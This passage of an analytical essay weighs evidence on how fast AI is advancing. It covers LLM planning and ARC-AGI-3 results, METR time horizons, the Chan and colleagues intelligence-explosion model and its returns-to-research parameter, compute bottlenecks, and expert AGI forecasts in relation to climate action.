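| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
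| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the random-name column bears on Kambhampati's objection. GPT-4.1 performed like a system that only retrieves answers. With random names, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 percent fewer and nearly matched the best classical planner. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Gemini's workings show that, even after the names were changed, it often recognised four of the eight problems from their structure, including the box-pushing game Sokoban. If recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse on the other four once they were renamed. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 141 to 134 on the problems it never recognised and from 104 to 97 on those it did. Memory may help a little, but it cannot account for most of the score.

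The same experiment weakens the argument that errors accumulate over long plans. Several correct plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a problem about scheduling a lift. A system that could not recover from mistakes would need an error rate of about one step in 2,500 to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. Lift plans are repetitive, so this result is not typical of hard planning, but the models Apple tested had failed at repetitive tasks too.

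Classical planners still have some advantages over LLMs. They solved 34 of the 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. They typically need seconds on a single processor, while an LLM needs a cluster of expensive chips and far more energy. They also never return an invalid plan, which an LLM may do at any time. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid these weaknesses by having the LLM write a planning program that people can verify once and then run cheaply. Kambhampati has recommended a similar approach for years, with an LLM proposing plans and a separate program checking them.

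### Unfamiliar games

In Blocksworld the model is given the rules, but LeCun's objection is more about situations where it has to work them out by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. A player enters a simple game on a coloured grid with no instructions, not even about how to win. It has to infer the rules and the goal by trying things, then reach the goal in few moves, because the scoring compares its number of actions with the number people need. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored under 1 percent.

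By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The set-up is the software around the model, which controls what it sees and what it can keep in memory between moves. With the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

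The standard score is the fairer basis for comparing models, and the 30-point gap shows how much the surrounding software matters. Either score is evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot learn how a new environment behaves. However, the environments tested are small grid games with a few possible actions and clear results, unlike the chemistry labs and building sites LeCun has in mind.

### METR's time horizons

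Puzzles and games are short compared with a research project. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, the evaluation organisation behind the time horizon, tries to measure performance on longer work. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of many tasks, most of them in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

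In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months METR measured in early 2025. An increase from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is close to their estimate.

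Forecasters inside METR did not expect this speed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having guessed in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed how long people would need for many of them.

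These numbers depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, that change alone cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that for AI a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

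A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current rate, so the error would matter less than it seems. The analyst could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the rate itself.

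### Reliability, judgement and the physical world

A 27-hour time horizon means that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing a 27-hour task, which is too unreliable for work such as running a power grid. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of work, the same system would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Failures in real tasks will not follow that rule exactly, but any system will have a much shorter horizon at the reliability that most jobs require.

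Ordinary work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's disclosures about their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, the horizons Naam inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because company staff give AI different tasks from those in the benchmarks and may judge the results differently. If the internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would put them about a year and a half behind. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, in which case the delay is getting longer.

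The clearest weakness is in work that no program can check. Companies improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can tell success from failure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, told reporters that he was not surprised.

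Judging which research is worth doing is a similar skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models' preferences with experts' on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time. They estimated that people would agree 77 percent of the time, since experts disagree among themselves. With only 92 pairs, guessing produces a score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times in 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. Newer models have not improved on it. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Astra, which got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, scored below chance, and two other new models scored near chance.

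A single small test in one field is limited evidence, but it agrees with METR's results and involves a skill that climate research needs. For example, a laboratory that can afford to test only five of five million new battery materials needs to know which five to choose.

LeCun's examples from physical tasks are hard to dispute. Robots still cannot reliably clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. His explanation, that they lack a world model, is less certain, because robots also have far less data to learn from than LLMs do, and every failed attempt takes time and sometimes breaks the robot. World models may solve the problem, but AMI Labs has yet to show that they do.

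### How much of the objection is left

LLMs can now do more than repeat plans they have read. That description fit GPT-4 fairly well, but repetition cannot account for a more recent score of 231 out of 360 on new problems with meaningless names. Errors also accumulate slowly enough that long tasks are within reach. LeCun's formula still describes reasonably well why success falls as tasks get longer, but the error rate in it keeps dropping.

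LeCun and Kambhampati could reply that they were talking about systems that only predict text, and that today's models are different. The planning results partly support this reply. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, an improvement that Corrêa and colleagues attribute to training for reasoning. Perhaps text prediction alone would never have been enough. But the argument would then no longer support its conclusion about timing, since companies added the missing training within a year or two and can add more.

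Kambhampati's point about verifiers has held up much better. It fits the fast progress in code and mathematics and the poor results on research proposals, and it offers a way to guess where AI will help the climate soonest. A program can check a schedule for charging electric buses or a simulated design for a turbine blade, but not whether a line of research on carbon removal will succeed in ten years or whether a town will accept a new power line. A superintelligence, as most people define it, would also have to be good at problems that programs can't check. Progress could still spread to those problems, either because skills learned on checkable ones carry over or because AI systems find better ways to train their successors.

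LeCun's point about the physical world also holds. A better catalyst has to survive in a reactor, and someone has to build the reactor. As long as robots cannot do that work, even an AI system that is excellent at planning will need people to run its experiments and build what it designs.

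## The forecast that automated AI research will lead to superintelligence

Many people who expect superintelligence soon think AI will master AI research first, which would then lead to mastery of science in general. AI research needs no robots, and a program can check much of its output, so the weaknesses of current systems matter less there than in a chemistry laboratory or on a building site.

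The fullest recent version of this argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They think AI systems will probably automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. On whether an intelligence explosion would follow, they say only that "preliminary evidence suggests that it could". They give no date or probability for superintelligence.

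### A workforce that runs on chips

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind AI systems. A company can use better software to develop the next improvement almost immediately, but using a better chip takes years because it requires factories and construction.

To estimate how many AI researchers one company could run, they start with OpenAI, which has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Then

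10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

The estimate allows for an error of a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. A leading AI company now employs thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, which may be wrong. It also assumes that they would use all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for ChatGPT's customers.

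If this workforce makes AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. Human research has at most a very slow version of this loop. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, but Chan and colleagues think an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years.

But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. In computer chips, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The loop therefore speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

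### What r means

The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance between the two. If the total research effort so far doubles, AI software efficiency doubles r times. At r = 2, for example, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient.

The effect on the pace of progress takes two steps to derive. Call software efficiency A and the total research effort so far R. By the definition of r,

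A ∝ R^r, so R ∝ A^(1/r).

After full automation, the workforce is proportional to A, because more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Each day, this workforce adds an amount proportional to A to the total R. The percentage growth of R is therefore proportional to A/R, and A grows r times as fast in percentage terms:

growth rate of A ∝ A/R ∝ A^(1 − 1/r).

At r = 1 the exponent is zero, so the growth rate stays constant and each doubling of efficiency takes equally long. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 1.5, for example, the exponent is one third, so software must become 1,000 times as efficient for progress to be ten times as fast.

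The table applies this rule to several values of r, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Efficiency gain needed for a tenfold pace | Time after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | Never reached | Never |
| 1 | 100% | Never reached | Never |
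| 1.07 | 96% | About 2 million billion | 7.6 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 1 million | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 79% | 1,000 | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 72% | 130 | 1.2 years |

An r slightly above 1 therefore meets the definition of an explosion without producing one in practice. A gain of 2 million billion is probably more than physics allows, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches such limits.

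In the supplement to their paper, they use a more general formula:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the workforce, β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds things up at any given moment. They define r as λ/β. With E proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which matches the simple rule only when λ is 1. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 3.4, then 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. A tenfold pace requires 8.5 doublings, a gain of about 370-fold, and the first nine doublings take 17 months, which is why they find that progress could become ten times faster than today's within about 1.5 years of full automation.

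A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. According to the same paper, extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, which would put λ below 1. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that λ cannot exceed 1 in the standard version of the formula. Setting λ to 1 and leaving r at 1.39 lengthens the time from 17 months to 23 and raises the efficiency gain from 370-fold to about 3,900-fold.

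The formula cannot hold for long, though, because it implies that software would become infinitely good about two months after reaching the tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down at that extreme, since some problems have to be solved in order and chip speed is limited. Economists have tested the formula only against growth of a few percent a year.

### Where the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from

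Chan and colleagues took their values from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in efficiency with the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort, in each of three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models.

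The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90 percent range is 1.07 to 3.21, with the lower end barely above the threshold. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below the threshold, so the loop could well die down in those fields.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. Language models use residual connections, a trick for training very deep networks that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the work behind it. If the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher. Estimates of r could also be too high, because computing power grew quickly over the same years and some of the progress they credit to research effort may have needed bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot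 of computing power but fairly small ones with little.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not count papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, both as continuous growth rates, while the training efficiency of language models grew at 1.1. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. Dividing the growth of output by the growth of inputs gives

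r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is just under 1, though it doesn't account for anything OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere. An r between 1.2 and 1.9 is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but so is an r slightly below 1.

### Computing power, the biggest objection

Researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers with no additional chips could have far more ideas but could not test them all.

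Ho and Whitfill calculate in their appendix that if computing power has two thirds of the weight and stays fixed while the workforce grows, their estimates of r fall by two thirds, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.4 to 0.63, all below 1. Applying the same cut to λ in the supplement makes each doubling take 46 percent longer than the one before. Efficiency would then double fewer than three times in 17 months, instead of nearly nine.

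Chan and colleagues do not make this cut. They state their result on the condition that "no other bottlenecks emerged" and discuss computing power separately, so readers could easily miss the limitation. The people who estimated r also published a correction that would reverse the "ten times faster within 1.5 years" result. That correction is uncertain too, because its two-thirds weight rests on a guess about how companies divide their spending, and computing power is still growing fast.

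Even a loop that dies down could begin with a burst of progress. Going from several thousand human researchers to several million AI researchers is a thousandfold increase. If labour has one third of the weight, progress speeds up by the cube root of 1,000, which is ten. A formula in the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* makes it harder to replace chips with labour. With today's chips, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would raise the pace only about thirtyfold. Yet if labour and computing power start with equal weight, a thousandfold larger workforce gives

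(0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^−0.2)^−5 ≈ 10.

So whether progress keeps accelerating depends on r, but a large one-time jump could happen at any value of r. In practice the jump would be smaller or more gradual, because the automated researchers would run on chips that experiments also need and because companies automate their work in stages.

The only data on whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion support either answer, depending on the model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two models to them. In the baseline model, companies can largely replace computing power with research labour. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so labour is a poor substitute for computing power and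 the explosion does not happen. More efficient algorithms would not change the second result, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for frontier training in the same proportion.

Which model fits reality depends on how much researchers can learn about a large system from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs, but that such runs may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. We would learn more from that experiment than from more modelling, and an AI company could afford to run it.

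### Data, stubborn tasks and slow processes

Data may also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because models learn from their own attempts. AI research suits this approach because a system can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. Feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that are superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman at everything, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. This matters a good deal for the claim that AI will solve climate change, because developing a new battery or cement also depends on slow feedback.

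Tasks that AI cannot do yet are another brake. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process runs at most

1 ÷ (1 − s)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Automating half the work at most doubles the speed, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90 percent. The last tasks are therefore worth the most, and companies have a strong incentive to automate them too. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond.

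Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model from July 2026 in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. They admit that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

A large training run can last three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation the third doubling of efficiency takes less time than that, and the ninth takes two weeks. The calculation therefore holds only if most gains come from improving a model after its main training, or if training becomes much shorter. Both are happening to some extent, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

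Ord shows mathematically that if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, progress can't become infinite in a finite time. Suppose first that there is no minimum, and each generation halves the time needed to build the next. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than, say, a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Progress can still accelerate enormously, with each generation improving by more than the last. Ord's argument therefore rules out the most extreme version of the explosion, but not a tenfold speed-up.

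Ord raises a different problem that seems to me more serious for forecasts of superintelligence. Models like this one measure efficiency, so they describe AI researchers becoming more numerous, not more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill make the same point by arguing that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would achieve very little. Chan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could be too cautious, because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Either way, the calculation estimates how quickly software might improve, but not how much improvement a superintelligence requires.

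### What the companies report

If the loop has begun, it should show up inside the companies that build AI. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies track how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. Chan and colleagues cite its figures for Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

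That is very fast growth, but it measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of progress. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did that 26 percent instantly, the whole process would run only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up much of the other 74 percent, so the total speedup could be larger.

Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation now uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the research workforce would have grown almost sevenfold, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that progress has sped up by nearly that much. Either an agent's day is worth far less than a person's, or extra labour speeds up research less than one would hope.

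AI companies and their critics disagree about how much staff productivity gains speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed among its staff. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research interprets this as about a fortyfold gain and guesses that making everyone work five times as fast would be enough. Because these figures differ eightfold, any forecast based on staff productivity is very rough.

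The best evidence on speed comes from an outside evaluator, METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen staff interviews and had access to internal data. It published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the present acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration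 in the next year.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so nobody outside can check the conclusion. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate also fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. AI progress has also accelerated before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. I would still take METR's figure seriously, because a doubling on top of that earlier acceleration is hard to dismiss as noise.

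Google has described its use of AI more vaguely. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, it says that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though how much depends on the task. The statement doesn't show whether progress has sped up.

People still make the most important decisions at these companies, including the choice of research direction at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR about "signs of life". Chan and colleagues think that the gains are not yet large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

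### Is the forecast baseless?

Hattiangadi and colleagues were replying to this paper in November when they called the expectation of AGI soon "baseless". They wrongly write that Chan and colleagues predict fully automated AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues give a "tentative" extrapolation of METR's time horizons, on which AI could do research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and write that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". Even if full automation arrived in mid-2028, the tenfold pace would come around the end of 2029 by the paper's numbers.

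Their main argument is that nobody has a roadmap to AGI, since anyone who knew how to build it would have done so already. This is true, but Chan and colleagues do not claim to know how. They expect a very large automated workforce to find out, just as human researchers with no step-by-step plan found out how to build systems that write software. The lack of a roadmap does make forecasting harder. Nobody can count the discoveries left between current AI and AGI the way an engineer can count the steps left in building a bridge, so a trend may continue all the way to AGI or stop one discovery short.

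The stronger part of the reply is that AGI may face an unknown conceptual obstacle. Every estimate of r comes from years in which researchers were improving fairly similar methods. If AGI needs an idea from a branch of cognitive science that does not exist yet, the returns on improving today's methods are little help in predicting how long finding that idea will take. LeCun's world models could be such an idea. A workforce a thousand times larger might find the missing idea quickly, or it might keep improving methods that cannot lead to AGI.

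They also argue that writing and debugging code is "hardly sufficient". Anthropic would partly agree. *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code. By Pistillo and colleagues' count, Claude already writes over 90 percent of the code in Anthropic's codebase, yet progress there has roughly doubled, not increased tenfold. Current models' poor results at judging research proposals also support the argument. But Chan and colleagues cite an AI system that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and others that in some situations predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. One automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be somewhat laxer than at the main conference. These successes are limited, but Hattiangadi and colleagues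 are wrong to say there is "no evidence" that AI could find the way to AGI.

They then ask why machines we build should be able to build something more intelligent than us when we cannot. But people have often built machines that do what their makers can't. The programmers of chess computers could not have beaten the world champion themselves. AI researchers also wouldn't need to be cleverer than human ones to get further if there were millions of them working day and night.

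Hattiangadi and colleagues call the claim that AGI is near "highly uncertain", and their arguments support that description. A few lines later they call the claim "pure speculation" and conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe must be vanishingly small. Their arguments do not support that conclusion. A 50 percent chance that some unknown obstacle will delay AGI for decades would halve the probability of AGI soon, whatever it was before. To bring that probability close to zero, they would have to be almost certain that the obstacle exists, and by their own account nobody understands the route to AGI well enough to know that.

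The evidence for this forecast is weak for a claim this large. It consists of estimates of r that are mostly above 1 but could fall below it, and a measured doubling of the pace at one company, which outsiders cannot fully check. This is much too little to support the confident dates that some company leaders give, but it is enough that a government planning for 2035 should consider both a world with superintelligence and a world without it.

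## How far expert forecasts differ

Forecasts of advanced AI published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but much of it comes from people forecasting different events. Few of the forecasts give a date for superintelligence.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known early date comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the writers, called the group "highly uncertain" when they posted it. Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI, later said that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its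 possible destruction of humanity*).

The group's dates then moved later, then earlier. Around the turn of 2026, the group expected superintelligence in 2034, the Irish Examiner reported. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August the dates hardly changed.

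In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

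They changed their minds mainly because METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

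| What they extended or modelled | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point of general AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

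The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in those sources would shift most of the dates together. If the true speed-up at Anthropic were at the low end of METR's range, the group would have had much less reason to revise its forecast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

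### Panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The panel answered the questions for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) between 20 April and 11 May. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

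The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance of 2065 or earlier. Dropping the assumption makes the forecast noticeably later:

0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent by 2050.

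The chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines two medians, but the usual summary, "experts expect AGI by 2050", overstates what they believe.

In August 2026, Anthropic compared its own staff's expectations of AI with those of the American public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It also reports that when the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, median US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4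 percent for the public.

In the largest well-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey took place in autumn 2023, before companies released reasoning models. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

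Müller and Bostrom (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) are among the few who asked directly about superintelligence. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people, including conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited researchers, and 170 answered. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that by 2040 AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years of that point, and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

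As of November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert.

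| Forecaster | When asked | Event | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and a model of automated research |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Personal judgement |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Personal judgement |
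| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 | Survey |
| US adults | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 | Survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for experts | Median 2047, if before 2100 | Survey |
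| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Survey |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 | Survey |

Of these nine forecasters, only the AI Futures Project clearly predicts superintelligence itself within ten years, although Mowshowitz describes his forecast as superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project's most cautious forecast was 2034, and its date has since moved much closer. Patel's forecast would also count if superintelligence only required matching the best experts, not greatly outperforming them.

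The spread in forecasts matters to anyone who would rather wait for AI than cut emissions now. If CO2 emissions stayed at their 2026 level, the world would warm by about another 0.45°C in the 23 years between 2027 and 2050.

### Why the dates differ

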